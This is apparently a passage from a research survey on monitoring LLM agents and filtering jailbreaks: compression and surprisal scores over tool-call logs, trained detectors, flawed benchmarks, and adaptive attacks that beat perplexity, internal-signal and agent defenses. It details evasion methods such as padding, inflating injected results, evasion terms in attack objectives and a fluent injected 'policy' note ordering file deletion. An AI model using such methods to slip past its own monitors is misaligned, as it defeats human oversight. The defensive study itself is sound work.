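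The last two columns differ in what they divide by, and raw length is the simpler choice. *A compression based framework for the detection of anomalies* (De la Torre-Abaitua, Lago-Fernández and Arroyo, 2019) divides by the compressed length of the new text alone, $C(x)$, which works better when a run repeats itself. Suppose an agent makes the same unfamiliar 100-byte call 20 times. gzip stores the call once and then refers back to it, so the run adds only about 100 bytes. Dividing by the raw length of 2,000 bytes gives 0.05, which is lower than the routine run's score. The run compresses to about 120 bytes on its own, and dividing by that gives 0.83.

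Normalized compression distance, or NCD, compares two texts symmetrically:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(y \mid x)}{C(y)} \quad \text{if } C(y) \geq C(x)$$

If $C(x)$ is larger, the texts swap roles. The numerator is the number of extra bytes needed to compress the text with the larger compressed size after the compressor has processed the other. An NCD near 0 means the texts are nearly the same, and one near 1 means they share almost nothing. If the routine run and one normal run compress to 700 bytes each and to 850 bytes together, their NCD is 150/700, or 0.21.

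NCD works best on texts of similar size. The routine run in the table would have an NCD of 0.77 against the whole baseline of 15 runs, and the unfamiliar one 0.98, because the baseline is much larger than either run. An operator who prefers NCD should compare the new run with each normal run separately and keep the smallest distance. This takes one compression per normal run, rather than the single compression needed for the conditional length.

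Both measures approximate quantities from Kolmogorov complexity theory. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) explains that the complexity of two texts together equals the complexity of the first plus that of the second given the first, up to a small logarithmic term. Subtracting $C(B)$ from $C(Bx)$ therefore estimates the length of the shortest program that produces the run from the normal logs. The ideal distance behind NCD uses the larger of the two conditional complexities, because a single one can mislead. For example, a very short description is enough to turn the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, but the reverse takes a long one.

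This asymmetry is a weakness for a monitor. If an attacker makes an agent stop halfway through its task, the log contains nothing new and the conditional length is close to zero. NCD would detect the missing half, because a complete run doesn't compress well given only half of one, but it would also flag harmless runs that happen to be short.

### What to record and what to strip

*TraceAegis* (2025) checks agents' behavior against profiles of normal runs, using only the inputs and outputs of each tool and the order of the calls. An operator can collect these data at the gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which are often confidential. These data also suit a compressor. Reasoning text would probably add noise, since a model words the same thought differently from one run to the next.

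The log needs to include the contents of tool calls as well as the tool names. Zavrak (2026, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*) trained detectors on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The best AUROC was about 0.64 when the detectors used only the tool names, a hash of the arguments, and the length of each response. The same kind of model reached 0.917 with numerical representations of the contents of the arguments and responses. The attacks mostly changed the contents of calls and not which tools were called, so a log of tool names would look normal.

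Call contents include timestamps and identifiers. A random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits carries 128 bits, so no compressor can store it in fewer than 16 bytes on average. Twenty calls with one such identifier each would add at least 320 bytes to every run, nearly three times the score of the routine run above. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests on system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) by keeping only each call's type number.

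An operator can't replace every identifier in an agent's log with a placeholder, because some attacks change only an identifier and would then leave no trace. Zavrak's test data include attacks that only replace an argument, such as a file path, with one the attacker chose. One of the detectors caught 36.8% of these, compared with 86.9% of attacks that altered both the arguments and the responses.

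A reasonable compromise is to replace values that carry no meaning, such as timestamps and request numbers, and to keep recipients, web domains, file paths and payment amounts. The operator can relabel values that vary legitimately, such as customer numbers, by their order of appearance in the run. It is then still possible to tell from the log whether the agent emailed the customer whose record it looked up. Some fields are better checked without a compressor. A list of approved recipients would catch the theft in the example immediately, while the new address barely changes the compressor's total.

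### Run length and gzip's memory

gzip looks back over only the last 32 kilobytes, which is about 16 runs of 2,000 bytes. An operator with 10,000 normal logs who joins them all into one file is really comparing each new run with the last 16, and the score depends on which ones happen to come last. A long new run causes a further problem, because it pushes the normal logs out of memory as gzip reads it. After the first 32 kilobytes, gzip compares the run only with itself. A single web page returned by a tool can be longer than that. Hurwitz and colleagues note that NCD drifts toward 1 once the texts no longer fit in the window, so even two copies of the same long log can look unrelated.

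The operator can solve the first problem by splitting the normal logs into groups that fit in the window, scoring the new run against each group and keeping the lowest score. With 10,000 logs, this takes several hundred compressions per run. The operator can also use zstandard, a newer compressor that can build a dictionary from sample files in advance. The score is then the compressed length of the new run with that dictionary loaded, so the normal logs need no further processing. The operator can cut a long run into pieces, score each piece against the baseline and keep the highest score. As with windowed perplexity, longer runs then cause more false alarms.

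Wang and colleagues rejected gzip for logs, partly because of its short memory. They also objected that it works on bytes, when the natural unit of a log is an entry, and that it finds accidental patterns across the boundary between two runs. In their example, joining 1234 and 1235 creates the pattern 34123, which occurs in neither. Their own compressor builds a grammar by replacing each repeated series of entries with a new symbol. The score of a new run is the number of symbols it adds to the grammar. With a grammar built from 1234, 1235 and 1237, 1239 adds two symbols and 2238 adds four.

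Their tests also show why a score needs to allow for length. On logs from xlock, a program that locks the screen, one normal run of about 21,000 system calls added 776 symbols, while two attacks of fewer than 500 calls each added 183 and 176. Per call, the attacks added 0.37 and 0.38 symbols, and the highest value for any normal run was 0.11. But a per-call average is easy to dilute, just as whole-prompt perplexity is. If the 183 symbols were spread over 21,000 calls, the average would be 0.009. Wang and colleagues therefore report the runs with the highest totals as well as those with the highest rates.

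### Worms, server logs and web requests

Compression scores have done well on several kinds of computer traffic, mostly in small tests. *Analyzing Worms and Network Traffic using Compression* (Wehner, 2005) used NCD to sort internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, into families of related versions. In a collection of 719 worms, 284 had at least one relative. Matching each worm to its nearest neighbor found the right family for 179 of them and gave 39 wrong matches. The method needs no knowledge of how the worms work, and it remained useful, though less accurate, on worms whose creators had compressed them.

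Wehner also wrote two extensions for Snort, a widely used program that watches network traffic for attacks. One raises an alarm when a session's compression ratio falls outside a set range. Encrypted traffic hardly compresses, so this can reveal readable text on a port meant for encrypted logins, which suggests that someone has taken over the server. The other computes the NCD between each session and a recording of a known attack, and raises an alarm below 0.8. A repeat of the recorded attack scored 0.608, and a variant that opened access to the machine differently scored 0.638. Copying the entire website caused no false alarms. The test covered one attack on one server, and this extension measures similarity to a known attack rather than distance from normal behavior. An operator with logs of past hijackings could measure both.

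The strongest results using only normal logs come from two software bugs. Wang and colleagues recorded every line of code that a web server executed while it handled 500 requests correctly. They then scored 1,000 more requests, two of which had timed out because of a rare timing error. Out of nearly 5,000 sequences in the new log, the two faulty ones added 41 symbols each, and the next highest added three. In a second server, the three faulty requests out of 1,003 added 27 symbols each, and every other sequence added at most one. In that second bug, each step from one line to the next was valid, so a detector that only checks pairs of consecutive steps would probably have missed it.

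De la Torre-Abaitua and colleagues applied compression to web requests. They divided 8,000 requests into files, each containing only normal or only malicious requests. For each new request, they computed the ratio of extra bytes to $C(x)$ with every file, then trained a standard classifier on these ratios. With 80 files, the classifier was 95% accurate on a balanced test set, with an AUROC of 0.975. With eight files, accuracy was only 84%. gzip's limited window may explain part of the difference. A request averages about 145 bytes, so each of the eight files is about 145 kilobytes long and gzip can use less than a quarter of it, while each of the 80 files fits in the window. Having more files also gives the classifier more ratios to use.

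De la Torre-Abaitua and colleagues used the same procedure on spam text messages, with 90% accuracy, and on domain names generated by malware, with 94% accuracy. Most of the domain names are under 20 characters, so compression can work on very short texts when the baseline is long and the two kinds of text differ in spelling. But the classifier learned from thousands of labeled attacks, which an operator trying to detect unknown hijackings doesn't have.

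Hurwitz and colleagues compared compression with conventional classifiers on malware and news articles. With the full datasets for training, compression identified malware families with 93.6% accuracy, against 85.2% for the best conventional method. It was slightly worse at sorting news by topic, at 90.6% against 92.7%. Agent logs combine both kinds of data, with passages of free text inside rigid machine formats. Replacing gzip with a language model would not necessarily help. Hurwitz and colleagues report that language models compress text better but give unpredictable results with NCD, probably because two unrelated texts joined together look unlike anything in their training data.

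### What has been tried on language-model agents

gzip has at least one recent use on the transcripts of language models. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three models talk to each other for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, to see whether the conversations would narrow. They used gzip to measure how much a conversation's own history helps to compress what comes next. As controls, they replaced the true history with one from another conversation, with a shuffled version and with a reversed version. The advantage of the true history grew later in the runs, by 0.0067 over borrowed histories, 0.0140 over shuffled ones and 0.0144 over reversed ones.

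The effects are small and the study is unrelated to security, but its controls would be useful in a test of a monitor. If an agent's new run compresses equally well after its own earlier logs and after another agent's, the score mainly reflects a shared file format. If shuffling the calls in the baseline doesn't change the score, the score doesn't depend on their order.

Kong and colleagues also found that new words are a poor sign of new meaning. Vocabulary kept growing throughout the conversations, while their meaning stayed close to where it began. When they raised the setting that controls randomness from 0 to 2, one model used about 36 times as many different words, yet the variety of meaning within its conversations fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A compressor has to store every new word, so such text would get a high novelty score.

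A search of arXiv found no published test of a compression-only score as a security monitor for language-model agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), and none of the monitors works by lossless compression. Abbasi and colleagues warn that they may have missed some detectors, so a test may exist, but the method has been studied little, if at all.

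Results from server logs are unlikely to carry over in full to agent trajectories. Wang and colleagues' grammar reduced 3.3 million web server log entries to 2,793 symbols because a server handles the same kind of request in almost the same way every time. A language model given the same task twice may call tools in a different order, phrase its searches differently and recover from errors in new ways. Normal runs would also add many bytes, so a hijacked run would have to be much stranger to stand out.

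### Surprisal inside a trajectory

A language model can play the role of the compressor. With earlier material in the model's context, the total surprisal of a new run takes the place of the extra bytes. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, use this idea on single tool results, scoring each result $x$ under two contexts:

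$$S_k(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\ln P(x \mid c_k), \qquad G(x) = S_1(x) - S_0(x)$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$, $c_0$ contains only the description of the tool's format, and $c_1$ adds the run's full history. $S_0$ should be high for a result that doesn't look like the tool's usual output. $G$ is normally negative, because the history makes a genuine result easier to predict, and it should rise if the result contradicts the history.

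In each of 53 customer-service tasks, they replaced one result and used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the replacement with the original. An error message in place of an order record raised $S_0$ in all 53 cases. A false payment identifier raised $G$ in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had already appeared in the run, and in none of the six where it hadn't. A false order status, such as one that makes an order appear eligible for a change, raised $G$ in 26 of 46 cases, about what chance would give.

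The false status was the most dangerous of the three. After an error message, the model's preferred next action often changed to rereading the order, which is sensible. After a false status, it changed in 15 cases, never to a check and nine times to an action that alters data, such as modifying an order. Surprisal was therefore highest for the result that did the least harm. Xu and colleagues used simple templates for the false results, and an attacker could choose more plausible ones.

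A false result also becomes part of the history used to score later results. In the same experiment, the false status and the false identifier did not consistently change the surprisal of the next result. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in robot planning. The attack targets a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. A surprise monitor compares each prediction with the camera image. Changes too small for a person to see caused errors in the model's estimate of a block's position, and the success rate on a pushing task fell from 87% to 32%. The monitor could detect single altered frames, but it was less reliable when the attacker altered the frames consistently, because each false frame then agreed with the ones before it. It missed changes to the goal image entirely, because the model never predicts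 the goal. An agent monitor that scores only tool results would also miss a manipulated task description.

Low surprisal is not reassuring either. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, point out that an agent can be confident about every word while it repeats the same useless step. They score each step by the largest of several warning signs:

$$r_t = \max\{U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}}(t),\ \beta D^{A}_o(t),\ \gamma D^{U}_o(t)\}$$

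where $U_t$ is the average surprisal of the informative words, $D_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition, and the last two terms measure how far a tool's result departs from the agent's call and how far the user's reply departs from the agent's message. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ put the terms on a common scale. The score for the run depends mostly on its worst steps, so a long uneventful run can't hide a short breakdown. Tayebati and colleagues built the score to predict which tasks an agent will fail, and they report improvements in AUROC of up to 37.1% over earlier measures of uncertainty. Failure and hijacking are different problems, since a hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task smoothly. The repetition term would still be a useful addition to a compression score that divides by raw length, which treats loops as routine.

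### Trained detectors and misleading benchmarks

The trained detectors show how much information tool calls contain. The best result in Zavrak's experiments, an AUROC of 0.975, came from an ordinary decision-tree model given only the mean and maximum of the text representations over each session. It had no information about the order of the calls, yet it outperformed networks that had it. If this holds in general, it weakens the case for compression, since sensitivity to the order of events is one of compression's main advantages over simple word counts. The text representations also capture similar meanings in different words, which gzip cannot do.

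Zavrak's data may make detection look easier than it is. All the attacks targeted a single model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector could partly be recognizing that model's style. A compressor would be just as likely to do so. The detector that used only tool names and lengths also did better when the same tasks appeared in both the training and test sessions, with an AUROC of 0.898 compared with 0.640 on new tasks. A compression score would benefit in the same way if it were tested on tasks already in its baseline, because the normal logs would contain near-copies of the harmless test runs.

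Abbasi and colleagues tested for this kind of failure on two collections of agent runs, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. A detector based on word counts and trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.999 on that collection. The program that generated the runs had used different templates for harmless and attacked ones, and even the token "2026" was common in harmless runs and rare in attacked ones. On AgentDojo, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.520, no better than guessing. When trained on AgentDojo instead, it scored 0.996 there, largely because five fixed attack phrases appeared in almost every hijacked run and in no harmless one. A gzip-based score would pick up templates and stock phrases at least as well, so a near-perfect result on either collection would be weak evidence that it can detect attacks elsewhere.

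Length is another misleading cue. In AgentDrift, hijacked runs tend to have shorter tool results, and their average length had the largest weight in a detector based on ten behavioral features. But an attacker who writes the injected text also controls its length. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected result lowered the share of attacks caught by a combined detector from 77.1% to 3.3%. In AgentDojo, hijacked runs tended slightly toward longer results. Any test of a compression score should therefore include a detector that uses only the length of the run. The extra bytes grow with length, and dividing by length may not remove the effect completely.

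### Novel and harmful are different things

A compression score can indicate whether an agent has done something similar before, but not whether the agent should be doing it. Companies regularly give agents new tasks, connect new tools and change the format of existing ones, and each of these changes makes harmless runs harder to compress. Abbasi and colleagues measured a comparable effect by hiding tool names from their combined detector. As the share of recognizable tools fell from 100% to zero, its false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A new name may affect gzip less, since gzip can replace repeats of the name with references to an earlier use in the run, but a new tool also brings unfamiliar arguments and results.

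The opposite error, missing an attack, is more serious because many thefts use the same steps as normal work. An agent that handles invoices pays them every day, so paying a false one adds little to the log beyond a new account number. Attackers on older computer systems learned to imitate normal sequences of system calls for this reason. An attacker who hijacks an agent may not need to imitate anything, because the injected instruction usually asks for something the agent's tools already do. The instruction may appear in the log as new text, but so does every ordinary email the agent reads.

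Separate baselines for each kind of task would reduce both errors. An agent that summarizes documents doesn't need to send payments, so a payment would stand out against the logs of other summaries even if the company's agents make hundreds of payments a day. The operator would need to know the task from a source the attacker can't influence, such as the user's original request. The operator would also need enough normal runs of each kind of task, which small or new services may not have.

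A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request addresses the problem more directly. AlignmentCheck, from Meta, prompts a language model with the request and the actions so far to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with an open Llama model on AgentDojo, where it had an AUROC of 0.930 without training on those runs. But if 2% of runs were hijacked, only about one in ten of its alarms would be correct. It also calls a language model at each step, while gzip can score a whole run in milliseconds.

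An operator could use the compression score to choose runs for this slower check, which would focus it on new tasks and unfamiliar tools. Selecting by novelty alone would miss thefts that look routine, so the operator should also send the second monitor every run that moves money or data outside the company, and a random sample of the rest. The operator also needs to be careful about which runs join the baseline, because if a hijacked run scores low and the system automatically adds it to the normal logs, the next run like it will score even lower.

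## Testing against an attacker who knows the filter, and what limits any such filter

Most published detection rates for perplexity, entropy and compression scores come from tests in which the attacker did nothing to evade the score. A real attacker can study a deployed filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. None of these defenses is a perplexity filter, so the success rates don't carry over to perplexity filters, but the same testing method can be applied to them.

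### What a sound test includes

A test should begin by stating what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see output probabilities, and those who see only the final text. For a perplexity filter, the test should also state whether the attacker knows the reference model, the scoring rule and the threshold. Computer security researchers usually assume the attacker has full knowledge. Wagner and Soto (2002) justify this assumption in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* by pointing out that once many sites run the same detector, it is very hard to stop the code from leaking.

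Hiding the design also gives only limited protection. MELON, a defense for AI agents, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs. Nasr and colleagues used a search to attack a MELON-protected agent based on Llama 3.3 70B. They succeeded 76% of the time when the search used no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it used information about how MELON worked.

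The attacker's search also has to include the filter's score. For a windowed perplexity filter with threshold $T$, a suitable objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ \ln \mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) - \ln T\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is a large weight. As in the attacks that Boreiko and colleagues adapted, perplexity costs the attacker nothing below the threshold. Jain and colleagues' 2023 attack penalized it at every level, which made their filter look stronger than it was.

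Nasr and colleagues used a similar attack on Data Sentinel, a form of known-answer detection in which a specially trained model has to repeat a secret key. The attack's score combined the perplexity of the reply the attacker wanted with 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key under the detector's model. A good attack therefore had to hijack the main model while leaving the detector's answer intact. A language model wrote the attacks using the method section of the Data Sentinel paper, and improved through reinforcement learning. It bypassed the detector in every case. Here the attacker uses perplexity to track the search's progress, because it measures how predictable the desired reply has become.

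The attacker's budget has to be large enough for a failed attack to be useful evidence that a filter is robust. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each sample, and their search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the search attack and the participants tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. A single failed attack is weak evidence even if it was designed for the defense. Boreiko and colleagues tried weaker versions of their adapted PRS attack, and talked to the inventors of PRS, before they found one that worked well against their word-pair filter.

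The tester should fix the false positive rate before running any attacks, since a defense can look robust just because it blocks many inputs. The table gives some of Nasr and colleagues' results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defense running.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adapted search | Ordinary tasks completed |
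|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both stop the fixed attack every time. PIGuard, a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, also resists the adapted search best, but the agent completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain this resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

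Finally, the test should measure how often attacks succeed after filtering, which depends on the judge used to decide whether a reply is a jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 2,000 replies. The judge they used missed 18% of the jailbreaks, and another widely used one missed 42%. Such misses make a defense look better than it is. Judges can also make attacks look too strong. In work by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a string many times, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

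### Detectors that read the model's internal signals

Perplexity is a crude score, and a richer one might be harder to evade. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four detectors of internal signals mentioned earlier. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with the refusal direction, HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer, SaP checks a set of linear limits on one layer, and GradSafe uses gradients. They attacked each detector with GCG plus an evasion term, using the same kind of weighted sum that Jain and colleagues used for perplexity. Against HiddenDetect, the evasion term is the similarity between the prompt's internal state and the refusal direction. A weight of 0.05 or 0.1 was enough. The last row of the table is MTK, Zhang and colleagues' own detector.

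| Detector | Llama 2, before detection | Llama 2, after | Vicuna, before detection | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 48% | 90% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 50% | 81% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 17% | 88% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the success rates after detection by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed. This assumes that an attack's chance of success is independent of whether the detector misses it. If an attack succeeds half the time and the detector misses half the attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The first four detectors missed every attack on Vicuna, so the assumption makes no difference there. On Llama 2, HSF missed 72% of attacks, so the true rate could be between 39% and 67%.

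All four of these detectors use far more information from the model than a perplexity filter does, but it helped them little. An attacker who can compute a score can usually lower it, at least if the score changes smoothly with the prompt.

MTK may be an exception. At each layer of the model, it ranks a set of reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how highly the nearest harmless ones rank. It flags prompts whose ranks form an unusual pattern across layers. Ranks have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK through three substitute losses, each with nine weights. On Llama 2, the highest success rate after detection was 19%. In one setting the detection rate fell to 29%, but the attack jailbroke the model only 21% of the time.

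This is a good result, but it comes from MTK's own developers, and their test relies on gradients of substitute losses. PRS and Nasr and colleagues' search need only the score of each attempt, not gradients, and the study reports no attack of that kind on MTK. Until someone tries one, it is hard to tell whether MTK is robust or just difficult for GCG to attack.

### Mimicry in older security systems

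Security researchers had the same problem twenty years earlier with programs that monitor computers for unusual behavior. Wagner and Soto studied one called pH, which watches the system calls an application makes. During normal operation, pH records every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards, it counts the runs it has never recorded and slows the application as they accumulate.

Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm and $M$ the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

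$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

A finite-state machine can describe each set for pH, so a program can check whether they overlap in less than a second. Wagner and Soto took an existing attack on a file server and let the program insert any number of harmless calls between its steps. Almost any system call can serve as padding, because a call with an invalid argument has no effect but still appears in the record.

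The first search found no overlap because three of the calls in the attack could not occur in any sequence that pH accepted as normal. Wagner and Soto then dropped those three calls and changed the goal from opening a command shell to adding an administrator account to the password file. The program then found a sequence with more than a hundred harmless calls around the eight the attack needed, and every run of six calls in it was already in pH's record of normal behavior. They confirmed this with a separate checking program but did not build the working attack. A tester who had stopped after the first search would have concluded that pH was secure against this attack. The padding would also lower a novelty score that divides by the length of an agent's log.

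Network monitors had a similar weakness. A detector called PAYL compared the frequency of each byte value in a packet with its frequency in normal traffic. *Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, describes a worm built by Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee that observes a site's traffic and then pads itself until the frequencies match. Fogla and colleagues developed this into a general method in 2006 and called it polymorphic blending.

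Anagram was designed to resist such worms. It records every short byte sequence that occurs in normal traffic and, in its basic form, scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new. Wang and colleagues padded the worm with ordinary web addresses from the target site, but Anagram still detected every version because the worm had to carry its own code. That code took up at least 15% to 20% of each packet and contained sequences the site had never received. In 2009, Mason and colleagues weakened this kind of defense by generating machine code that resembles English prose.

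An instruction in plain English affects a language model without any machine code, so an attack may not contain the part of the message that gave the worm away.

### How much text a threshold lets through

Wagner and Soto could describe both sets exactly. For a language model, nobody can list the prompts that work, but one can count the prompts that pass the filter. If a string of $n$ tokens has a perplexity of at most $P$, its probability is at least $P^{-n}$. The probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1, so the number of strings that pass is limited:

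$$|A| \leq P^{n}$$

A perplexity threshold of 50 therefore lets through at most $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, suffixes of 20 tokens. Vicuna has about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of that length, so at most about one in $10^{56}$ passes the filter. Halving the threshold divides this maximum by about a million, and doubling the suffix length squares it.

This upper limit doesn't by itself guarantee that the attacker has any strings to choose from. The lower limit comes from the false positive rate. If ordinary text averages 3 nats per token, a typical string of 20 tokens has a total surprisal of 60 nats and a probability of about $e^{-60}$, or $10^{-26}$. About $10^{26}$ such strings therefore make up most of the ordinary text that users might write, and a filter with few false positives has to let nearly all of them through. This figure is rough because the surprisal of a string this short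 varies a lot, but an operator can't reduce the number of strings that pass far below it without rejecting harmless prompts.

A filter with any usable threshold can therefore reject almost every string and still leave an attacker a vast number to try. This doesn't mean that any of the remaining strings work as attacks, since a perfect classifier would also let through about $10^{26}$ harmless strings while stopping every attack. But unlike such a classifier, perplexity measures nothing connected with harm, so there is no particular reason to expect $A$ and $M$ not to overlap.

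Whether any typical strings also jailbreak a model, and whether an attacker can find them, depends on the model. Suppose one in $10^{20}$ of the typical strings jailbreaks a model. A million working suffixes then exist, but an attacker guessing at random would need about $10^{20}$ tries to find one. The attacker needs a signal to guide the search, such as gradients, token probabilities or the tone of a refusal. Such signals made fluent suffixes easy to find for Llama 2 and Vicuna, while ready-made ones hardly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference comes from the models, because the number of readable strings is much the same for all three.

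### Higher costs, hidden scores and several detectors at once

A filter that can be broken may still be useful if it makes attacks much harder. Perplexity filters somewhat increase the computation an attack needs, by up to about seven times for PRS on Llama 2. Nasr and colleagues report the number of queries the search needed before its first success, leaving out scenarios where it failed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a defense and between 21 and 46 with one of the four filters in the table. An attacker can easily make 46 queries. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

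Their competition had a more favorable result for one defense, MELON, which cut the share of human attempts that succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on from 11.1% to 0.4%. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, the share was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. The participants did not know which challenges had a defense. Needing extra attempts matters most to an attacker in a jailbreak, because each failure leaves a trace in the attacker's own account. With a prompt injection, the attacker can test attempts on a private copy of the agent and plant only the version that works.

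A defender could also keep part of the filter secret. Wang and colleagues propose that Anagram split each packet at random into several parts, keep the split secret and score each part separately, so that an attacker would have to make every possible part look normal. An operator of a perplexity filter could likewise choose the reference model or the window length at random. This should help against padding and suffixes that stay just below one known threshold. It should do little against text that is fluent throughout, because such text looks normal however the operator divides it. The logit-gap suffixes, for example, passed a GPT-2 filter although the search had never used GPT-2.

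Random choices also help much less when the attacker can try again. If an attack gets past the filter under a fifth of the possible reference models, and the operator picks one at random for each request, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A fixed secret choice avoids this problem, but an attacker can gradually learn it by probing.

An operator can also require each prompt to pass several detectors. This can only shrink the overlap between $A$ and $M$, but the detectors' false positives add up. How much the overlap shrinks depends on how different the detectors are. Boreiko and colleagues optimized PRS suffixes against windowed Llama 2 perplexity, and every suffix also passed the whole-prompt version, so adding that second score would have blocked none of them. SaP acts as a stack of filters because it flags any prompt that exceeds at least one of its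 linear limits. Zhang and colleagues defeated it by having the search reduce whichever violation was largest, and the same approach would work against any set of scores the attacker can compute.

Combining perplexity with a different kind of defense seems more promising, but the other defense also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing the prompts that a perplexity filter flags. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, paraphrasing with ChatGPT stopped nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes. When the researchers added a request that the paraphraser copy the suffix exactly, the defense stopped only 10% to 38% of attacks, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got through combinations of several detectors, but give no separate figures for these combinations.

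### Forcing attackers to write readable text

The best argument for a perplexity filter is that it forces attackers to write text whose meaning another defense can judge. A classifier that judges meaning can recognize a harmful request inside a story, but a GCG suffix has little meaning to judge. This benefit is shrinking because the strongest attacks are now readable even without a perplexity filter. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based searches unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. They used GCG against only one of the 12 defenses, and the successful attacks they print are mostly fluent English.

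Those attacks also show how hard readable text can be to judge. One was a note in the agent's data saying that company policy required deleting a certain file after every calendar change. Nothing in the note is harmful in itself, and a real company could have such a rule. The trained classifiers in the table missed most attacks of this sort, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the classifiers couldn't flag them without many more false alarms. A defense can recognize the attack only by taking into account that the user never asked for the deletion.

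Jailbreaks are easier in this respect, because the request itself is for something harmful. SelfDefend uses a language model to judge each prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it caught 99% of GCG prompts and flagged 4% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 55% of harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt an attack to SelfDefend, so the 99% may not hold against an attacker who knows the defense.

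Checking the model's reply avoids some of the difficulty, since the harm has to appear there however the attacker words the prompt. In the Purple Problem, where the model must not write the word "purple", checking the output for that word enforces the rule perfectly, while every input filter failed. Real harm has no such simple definition. In the same study, a standard harmfulness classifier used as an output filter rejected 64.3% of Llama 2's answers to a reading-comprehension test.

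People can judge readable text better than most classifiers, but they can't read everything. A perplexity filter doesn't help them choose what to read, because it sends them gibberish and lets fluent attacks through.
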